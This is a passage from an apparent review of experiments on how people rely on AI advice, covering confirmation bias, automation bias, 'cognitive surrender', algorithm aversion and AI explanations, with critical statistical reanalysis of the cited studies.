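In a second experiment, with 466 new workers, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 questions. The model had agreed with the majority answer on either 10 or 16 of those questions. Workers now relied more on the more accurate model (by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations, depending on the measure), and past agreement had no detectable effect overall. When the model was 80% accurate, workers seemed to rely on it slightly less if it had agreed with them more, but this difference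 could easily be due to chance.

A careful reasoner would also lean that way. Suppose a worker learns that the model was right on 16 of the 20 questions and remembers that it disagreed with her on ten. The model made only four mistakes, so she must have been wrong in at least six of those disagreements, and she has good reason to defer to it in future. If it disagreed with her on only four questions, she may have been right every time. Lu and Yin suggest a similar explanation, that workers who disagreed with an accurate model came to doubt themselves.

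One result does look like bias. Workers who knew that the model was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, even though they could learn little more about its quality from that agreement. The extra agreement did not make them follow the model more.

A third experiment varied whether workers agreed and disagreed with the model on questions people tend to feel sure about. Lu and Yin expected confident agreement to raise reliance and confident disagreement to lower it, but neither effect appeared consistently. Confident disagreement lowered reliance only among workers who had also agreed with the model on questions of that kind. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because the groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, and Lu and Yin had to exclude 94 of the 402 workers to make the groups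 comparable.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern with human advisers. In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021), Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung had people make simple visual judgements and then see the opinions of simulated advisers. People trusted an adviser more, and changed their answers more in response, if the adviser tended to agree with them when they felt confident. This let people tell better advisers from worse ones without learning the correct answers, as long as the advisers' mistakes were unrelated to their own. But when an adviser tended to make the same mistakes as they did, people without feedback trusted that adviser too much.

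Both pairs of researchers used tasks with known answers and controlled how often the adviser agreed, so they could see when agreement misled people. The main weakness of both studies is that judging speed dates for a one-dollar bonus, or patterns on a screen, is very different from diagnosing a patient. A clinician may also know better than these participants how often she is right.

### Psychologists, radiographers and self-diagnosis

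In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students read a description of a patient and made a first diagnosis. They then saw a triage recommendation from a mock AI system, covering how urgently the patient needed care and what kind. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

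Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased expert who is usually right would behave in much the same way. The more accurate she is, the more sceptical of contrary advice she should be. The experiment is evidence of bias only if participants discounted contrary advice more than their accuracy justified. This is hard to judge because participants reported both their own expertise and their own acceptance of the advice.

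*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* found a moderate correlation, about 0.37, between how often radiographers agreed with an AI's diagnoses and how much they said they trusted it. The same ambiguity applies here, since agreement may have produced the trust, or radiographers who already trusted the AI may have been more willing to agree with it.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, avoided this problem by randomizing whether the AI agreed with participants. They gave 81 people, most of them under 35, eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a spoken recommendation, and then chose and rated again. The recommendation supported their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

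Participants changed their diagnosis in 46% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and in 1% of those where it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, while contradiction lowered it by 0.09. They also took nearly twice as long to decide after a contradiction.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain the changes of diagnosis. Their case for confirmation bias rests mainly on the lopsided change in confidence. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence when the AI contradicted her as she would gain when it agreed. But this doesn't follow if she can change her answer. Suppose she gives her first diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each, and believes that the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. The table shows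 what she should believe under Bayes' rule.

| | First choice | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After the AI names her first choice | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| After the AI names the second option | 35% | 54% | 12% |

When the system agrees with her, her confidence in her answer rises from 60% to 88%. After a contradiction, she switches to the second option and is 54% sure of it. She has treated both recommendations as she should, yet her confidence ratings would look like the ones in the experiment.

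The participants' answers partly fit this account. Those who switched were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than in their old one (by 0.24 points), and those who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points. When Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared only the cases where people kept their first choice, the gap between agreement and contradiction was still about one point, which is more suggestive of bias. However, nearly everyone keeps a diagnosis that the AI supports, while those who keep one it rejects are likely to be the people who trust the AI least, so a small loss of confidence could be reasonable for them. To tell whether the responses were biased, the experimenters would have needed each person's probability for all three diagnoses and their estimate of the AI's accuracy. They also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell whether the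 participants changed their minds too often or too seldom.

The experiment mainly tested whether the AI's voice mattered. Participants heard half the recommendations in an expressive voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. They rated the expressive voice as more human and more trustworthy, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. Their confidence differed by 0.05 points between the voices (95% confidence interval about ±0.3 around that estimate), which rules out all but a small difference. The results for changes of diagnosis are too imprecise to rule out much.

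### Pathologists and false confirmation

Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on how clinicians work with AI, uses the term "false confirmation" for the error that occurs when the user and the system are both wrong and agree. Three papers examine this and related errors among pathologists. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analyses confirmation bias. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) analyses automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends that analysis. The three papers almost certainly describe a single experiment, since they all report 28 participants and the same task and image sets, and the two from 2024 report the same statistical result for time pressure.

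The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Each participant judged 20 images alone, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

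Participants' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

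The reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates. It understates how often a wrong AI overturned a correct judgement when it had the chance, because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, and a pathologist who makes a difficult estimate twice will sometimes land on the other side of 25% without any advice.

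To look for false confirmation, Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 estimates where the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the participant's final answer all erred in the same direction, and the final answer was more than five points off. The further the AI was from the first answer, the further the final answer stayed from the AI, with a slope of 0.61. They took this link as a sign of confirmation bias, but a participant with no preference for agreeable advice would produce it too. Suppose she always gives the AI the same weight w, so that

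final = (1 − w) × first + w × AI.

Subtracting the AI's estimate from both sides gives

final − AI = (1 − w) × (first − AI).

If participants moved 39% of the way towards every AI estimate, near or far, the distance left would always be 61% of the starting distance, and we would expect a slope of 0.61.

A fixed weight could explain the slope, so Rosbach and colleagues compared the weights participants gave to close and distant advice. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was within 15 points of a mistaken first estimate and erred in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. Participants also reported more confidence when the advice was close (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24).

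This comparison addresses the right question, but the evidence is weak. The weight of 0.60 comes from only 78 estimates and has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference between the two weights is about as large as its uncertainty. It is also hard to tell which of two estimates a person followed when the two are close. For the close advice only, Rosbach and colleagues required the final answer to err in the same direction as the AI, which alone could make the AI look more influential there.

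Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. Instead, the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, and they concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken the bias. They did not test the difference between the slopes, which is small enough to be due to chance. A simpler reading, based on the equation above, is that participants raised the AI's weight from 0.35 to 0.44 when they were in a hurry. A separate measure of reliance (0 for ignoring the AI, 1 for adopting its answer) also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55, and this increase was statistically significant. The researchers themselves suggest that automation bias may overshadow confirmation bias when time is short.

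Participants gave up a correct answer equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but the resulting wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. In the later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that participants who had more experience, or had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. This fits the scepticism that Bashkirova and Krpan saw among self-declared experts.

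A fairer test of false confirmation would compare pathologists who see an AI repeat their mistake with others who look again without help. If the second group corrected more of their mistakes, the AI's agreement would be doing harm. Rosenbacke's study of physicians who judged the risk of recurring ear infections also lacks this comparison. Rosbach and colleagues report that almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and that these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Shared mistakes are therefore a serious practical problem, but the study doesn't show how many the physicians would have caught on their own.

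### Advice that fits a stereotype

A person's prior view may also be a belief about a group. An official who thinks badly of an ethnic minority might follow a computer's advice when it counts against a member of that group but question the same advice about someone else. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this "selective adherence" and tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made simulated decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

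The first experiment, with 605 people, tested only automation bias. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert when other information in the case warned against the prediction. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also tested the effect of stereotypes. Participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a group stereotype, but the experiment detected no difference in this effect between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert.

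The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, whose behaviour matters most here. They too followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, or the effect in the second experiment may have been a fluke. Repeating the experiment with officials in a country that has had no such scandal would help to choose between these explanations.

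The experimenters did not first ask participants what they thought of each teacher, so they had to assume that participants' views matched the stereotype. But their design has an advantage over most others in this section, because a teacher's ethnic background gives no good reason to believe one prediction more than another. If people follow the same advice more readily when it counts against a minority teacher, they are treating her unfairly. This is true even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly to what they believe, because the unfairness comes from the stereotype they start with.

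## When do people accept an output in place of their own judgement?

The experiments on agreement needed participants who already had an opinion. A user often has a weak opinion or none, and can take the system's answer as her own. She may also have a correct opinion and give it up when the system contradicts her. Neither is a mistake if the system is usually right, so experimenters who want to show automation bias have to find or create cases where it is wrong.

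### From the cockpit to the clinic

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges, announced when something needed attention and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, but the students knew the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events about 3% of the time. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

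These students could check any output by looking at a gauge, so this is a clear case of overreliance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found a similar result with professional pilots a year earlier. Pilots in a simulator who got a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Cases in medicine are harder because a radiologist has no gauge to check a suggestion against. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions in advance. The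 first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced readers graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81% and 25%, and for very experienced readers 82% and 46%. Right suggestions probably helped readers too, so measuring the harm done by wrong ones would require knowing how the same people read the same images alone.

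*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. With only nine readers, the differences between the groups could reflect a few individuals, but they are in the same direction as those among the mammogram readers.

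Training in the use of AI differs from experience in the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

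Physicians given the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the errors lowered scores only on those cases, they lowered them by about 28 points. The errors affected these physicians despite the course. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

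### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

The three experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an obvious but wrong answer. In a famous question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents.

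In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, a chatbot shown next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

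The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to come up with on their own. People who worked alone got 54% of the questions wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot were equally able, its bad advice caused about 26 extra errors per 100 questions, and most of their other errors were mistakes they would have made anyway, which the chatbot confirmed. Some of what Shaw and Nave count as surrender is therefore the false confirmation described earlier.

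Their measure also doesn't capture how carefully a participant checked the chatbot's answer. They counted a participant who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer as surrendering if she gave that answer, and as offloading if she overrode it and got the question right. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, the participant rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who thinks hard about the bat-and-ball problem and is persuaded by a bad explanation counts as surrendering, as does someone who copies the answer without reading it.

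The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. They did get slightly more questions right (about 51%, compared with 46%), because the good advice helped more than the bad advice hurt. But people who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident.

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave expected the countdown to increase reliance, but it hardly changed how often people consulted the chatbot (50% of questions with the countdown, 54% without) or followed its wrong advice (72% and 75%). It did make them worse at the task. On one question that everybody had to answer without the chatbot, accuracy was 33% with the countdown and 47% without. The pathologists described earlier relied on their AI slightly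 more when hurried. The results may differ because the AI's estimate was already on the pathologists' screens, whereas asking a chatbot and reading its reply takes time.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half, and followed its right answers slightly more often. The table shows accuracy in the first and third experiments.

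| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Payment and feedback improved accuracy in every condition, including when people answered alone, so participants seem to have tried harder at the whole task. But the gap in accuracy between working alone and having a wrong chatbot did not shrink. It was about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them, though each person answered only one question alone, so the increase could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave always varied payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which of the two improved accuracy.

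### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had to answer. In practice, people can say they don't know, and a doctor who is unsure can order a test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to an AI affects whether people admit they don't know.

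All five used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always answer "I don't know". The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Sensible reliance on a good source therefore could not explain a drop in "I don't know" answers.

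In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers from the model. This time, people without the AI declined 44% and people with it declined 3%.

The second experiment added payment for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing by declining to answer. Participants also rated their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the AI or payment, average confidence was 30 and people got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the AI, average confidence was 76, and they got 10% right.

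This suggests that people erred mainly in what they believed about the answers. Under those payments, people earn more on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. Participants who had both the payment and the AI reported 74% confidence on average, but only 17% of their answers were right. They declined 2% of the questions, which is roughly what someone with that much confidence should do.

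The third experiment reminded people of the payment before every question and dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing. The fifth experiment (the fourth study, since the first had two parts) showed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines now do. The table gives the results of both.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
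| AI on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but would have less effect on those with an AI. They found no sign of this difference in any of the three experiments that tested it. Payment raised refusals by a few points whether or not people had the AI, though the increase was not always statistically significant. It also made people ask the AI for help less often when they had the choice. In the second row of the table, people with the AI would still lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

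The drop in correct answers shows that many people who would have answered correctly on their own gave the AI's wrong answer instead. If the AI had only replaced refusals with wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have stayed near 28%.

Neither this work nor Shaw and Nave's measures how often people go wrong in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half of the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model could not answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right about the rest. With such a system, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might well have given more correct answers. The experiments do show that people often fail to notice when a system of this kind is wrong, and become surer of themselves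 while using it.

### Testing the causes

Accepting an output saves effort, and in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept more errors when correcting them takes more work. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct one. Those who had to supply the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

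Beck and colleagues assigned the extra work at random, so their result is good evidence that people accept outputs partly to avoid the effort of rejecting them. Some participants may have seen that a figure was wrong and let it pass, so the result doesn't show that they missed the errors. Shaw and Nave's results also fit an explanation based on effort. Whether the chatbot was right had less effect on people who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying demanding thought, and on people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. But both groups may simply be better at answering the questions.

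Paying people for accuracy does not reliably reduce acceptance, which suggests that saved effort is not the whole explanation. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of a performance bonus, and Marcoccia and colleagues found a modest one. The largest change came in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people also learned after each question whether they had been right. Feedback may explain much of that change, since it let participants discover that the chatbot was often wrong, but the tasks and payments differed too much between the three studies to be sure.

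People may also accept an output because the system has been right before, and some of this extra acceptance is reasonable. Lu and Yin's workers, for example, relied more on a model once they knew it was accurate. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. The order should not matter, so this looks like a real bias. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study may have had a similar effect, but every reader saw them, so we cannot tell from the study how much they contributed. Participants in the chatbot experiments also had their own experience to go on, and any who had found ChatGPT usually right about simple puzzles had some reason to believe its answer about the bat and the ball.

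People can accept an output in place of their own judgement even when it is not fluently worded. The suggestions in the mammogram study were grades on a scale, and Skitka's students followed brief prompts from a monitoring aid. Many writers nevertheless blame the fluent, assured wording of language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that their data cannot separate fluency from trust or saved effort. Röthlingshöfer compared an expressive voice with a mechanical one and detected no effect on people's decisions, though a voice is only one part of how an answer comes across.

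The evidence on perceived authority comes mostly from questionnaires. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They answered the questionnaire after the task, so a good experience with the chatbot could have raised their trust. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about attitudes to AI a week before the task. Attitude was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors. This is still a correlation, and the sceptics' advantage depends on the AI making errors.

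Radiology residents' explanations suggest that authority influences their confidence more than the grades they assign. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave reasons for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the grade, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI, but greater trust was the main reason when they changed only their confidence. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these reports are weak evidence about causes. The Dutch experiments on teachers' jobs tested authority more directly, and participants followed the algorithm no more than the human expert.

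The last possible reason is that accepting an output lets people shift blame. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes automation bias as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the clinician to the system, and Shaw and Nave include responsibility in their definition of surrender. None of the experiments discussed here varied who would take the blame for an error. The closest evidence is a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). According to Marcoccia and colleagues, it found that people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they were accountable for accuracy. This fits the idea that people accept outputs to avoid blame, but accountability could also just make them more careful. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that they would answer for mistakes and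 others that the system's maker would, while paying both groups the same for accuracy.

### When people reject good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite error. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked all participants whether to tie their pay to its future forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had seen it make mistakes, and they judged it more harshly for them than they judged a person for larger ones.

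Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues combined the results of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). According to MIT Sloan (2025), where Lu works, people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to them. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human. For instance, many patients want a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if an AI is more accurate, because they feel their own circumstances matter.

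Those are preferences about who should decide. A patient who would never choose an AI doctor might still believe a diagnosis from an AI, so this result is compatible with automation bias. It also fits the paper's finding that people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, which suggests that what people say about AI is an imperfect guide to how they will use it.

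*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) is a more direct challenge, because it measured reliance and found it close to ideal. In the study, 132 online workers sorted 256 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. For three-quarters of the pictures, the workers saw an AI's answer, with darker shading where the AI was more confident. The AI was less accurate than people for one third of the workers, about as accurate for another third, and more accurate for the rest.

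All three groups did better with the AI than without it. The group with the weakest AI also did better than the AI alone, which they could not have done by copying it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared the workers' accuracy with an upper limit, the share of pictures that either the person or the AI got right, and judged that the workers came close to it.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concluded that there was no automation bias, but they defined the bias as always taking the AI's answer. Under that definition, someone who follows a bad system 80% of the time isn't biased. Their accuracy results are more persuasive, since workers did no worse with the weakest AI than without it, and they would have done worse if they had relied on it far too much. The researchers suggest three reasons for the good result. The workers were experts at recognising everyday objects, they had to state their confidence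 each time, and they saw the correct answer after every picture. A mammogram reader usually has expertise but not the other two advantages, and a novice reader usually has none of the three.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the human was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

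If an AI alone is right more often than a person who uses it, then overall her overrides introduced more errors than they corrected, and she would have done better to accept every answer. So users of a large class of systems reject too many good answers, even though they also accept some bad ones.

### What predicts too much or too little reliance

These findings may conflict partly because only some participants had their own answer before they saw the system's. The ChatBench workers, who relied on the AI too little, had first answered alone. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in experiments on advice typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Their own participants had low confidence when they worked alone (30 on average) and could ask the AI before committing to an answer. The experiments differ in many other ways, though, so confirming this explanation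 would require one that varied only whether people formed an opinion before or after seeing the advice.

Whether users see the system's errors probably matters as much. Dietvorst's participants became reluctant to use the algorithm after seeing it fail, and the workers who sorted pictures could adjust their reliance after every mistake. Users can't make this adjustment when they can't verify the output. A radiologist who wrongly accepts an AI's "normal" may not hear about the cancer for years, if at all, and until then she sees no error in the system's record. We should therefore expect people to rely too much on systems whose mistakes stay hidden, and to be reluctant to use systems whose mistakes are conspicuous, such as a navigation app that sends a driver down a closed road.

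Skilled users are less likely to accept a wrong output because they have their own answer and reason to believe it, but their skill may fade if they stop practising. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who used an AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths without the AI's help fell from 28% to 22% after they had used it extensively. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. If the AI did cause it, relying on a good system gradually makes people less able to notice when it goes wrong.

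The same habits can amount to relying too much on one system and too little on another. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose people always behaved this way, and found the right answer whenever they rejected a wrong one. With a system that is right half of the time, they would get 56% of the questions right, which is better than accepting every answer, but they would still accept most of the system's mistakes. With a system that is right 95% of the time, they would get 89% right, and would do better to accept every answer. The two strategies are equally good when the system is right about 73% of the time. A user who cannot check a system's outputs cannot tell from her own experience whether its accuracy is above or below that figure.

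## Do explanations, warnings and forced second looks help users catch errors?

Designers have tried to help users who cannot check an output by showing them more about it or by making them think before they accept it. With such an aid, users may accept fewer wrong outputs only because they have become more suspicious of everything. The aid helps them catch errors only if they reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting many more right ones, so a good experiment has to include both right and wrong outputs.

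### Explanations of a prediction

Many of the explanations researchers have tested are feature-based, meaning they list how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a popular way to produce them. To explain a patient's pneumonia score, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of her record, with a higher temperature in one and slower breathing in another, and runs the program on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her real record. The formula shows how much each of her findings raised or lowered the score. SHAP, a related method, divides the prediction among the inputs according to what each contributes.

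Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) note in *Expl(AI)ned* that the two methods can explain the same prediction slightly differently. Both methods explain wrong scores as readily as right ones, and the hope is that users will notice when the reasons are bad.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help users catch errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions they were shown came from a standard model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.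 The biased models' heat maps often highlighted parts unrelated to the disease.

Clinicians were 73% accurate on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations therefore recovered about two points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

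Heat maps worked better in a factory task. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which people without expertise judged product quality with an AI's help. Those who saw heat-map explanations overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 65.8% for those who saw only the predictions. They also followed slightly more of its accurate predictions (95.2% versus 92.9%), so the explanations had not just made them more suspicious of the AI.

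The results probably differ because a person can look at a marked spot on a product and see whether it is damaged, whereas a clinician who looks at a marked spot on a lung still has to work out what the shadow is. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify the answer. This would explain why explanations help least when users can't check the output, which is when they need help most. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, so they don't test the idea directly.

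Extra information that doesn't help users check an AI's recommendations can even lead them to follow more of the wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study on lending. Participants followed 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations with no explanation, 62.5% with a feature-based explanation, and 70.9% when the AI also predicted the financial outcome of each choice. A predicted profit may look like a reason to make the loan, but that prediction can also be wrong.

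### Which explanations people believe

Explanations can also teach users about the world, and Bauer and colleagues tested whether people learn selectively from them. In their first experiment, 607 people played an investment game. Players saw ten traits of a borrower and decided whether to invest ten units of money. The money doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise. Players made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction, then repeated the first ten without it. One group also saw LIME explanations with the predictions.

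The explanations showed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, that patient ones were more likely to, and that agreeableness hardly mattered. Players already leaned towards the first two beliefs, but had relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait. While they could see the explanations, they adjusted their decisions to fit all three patterns. Afterwards they kept the extra weight on competitiveness and patience, but went back to relying on agreeableness. The table shows how often each group made the more profitable choice.

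| | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

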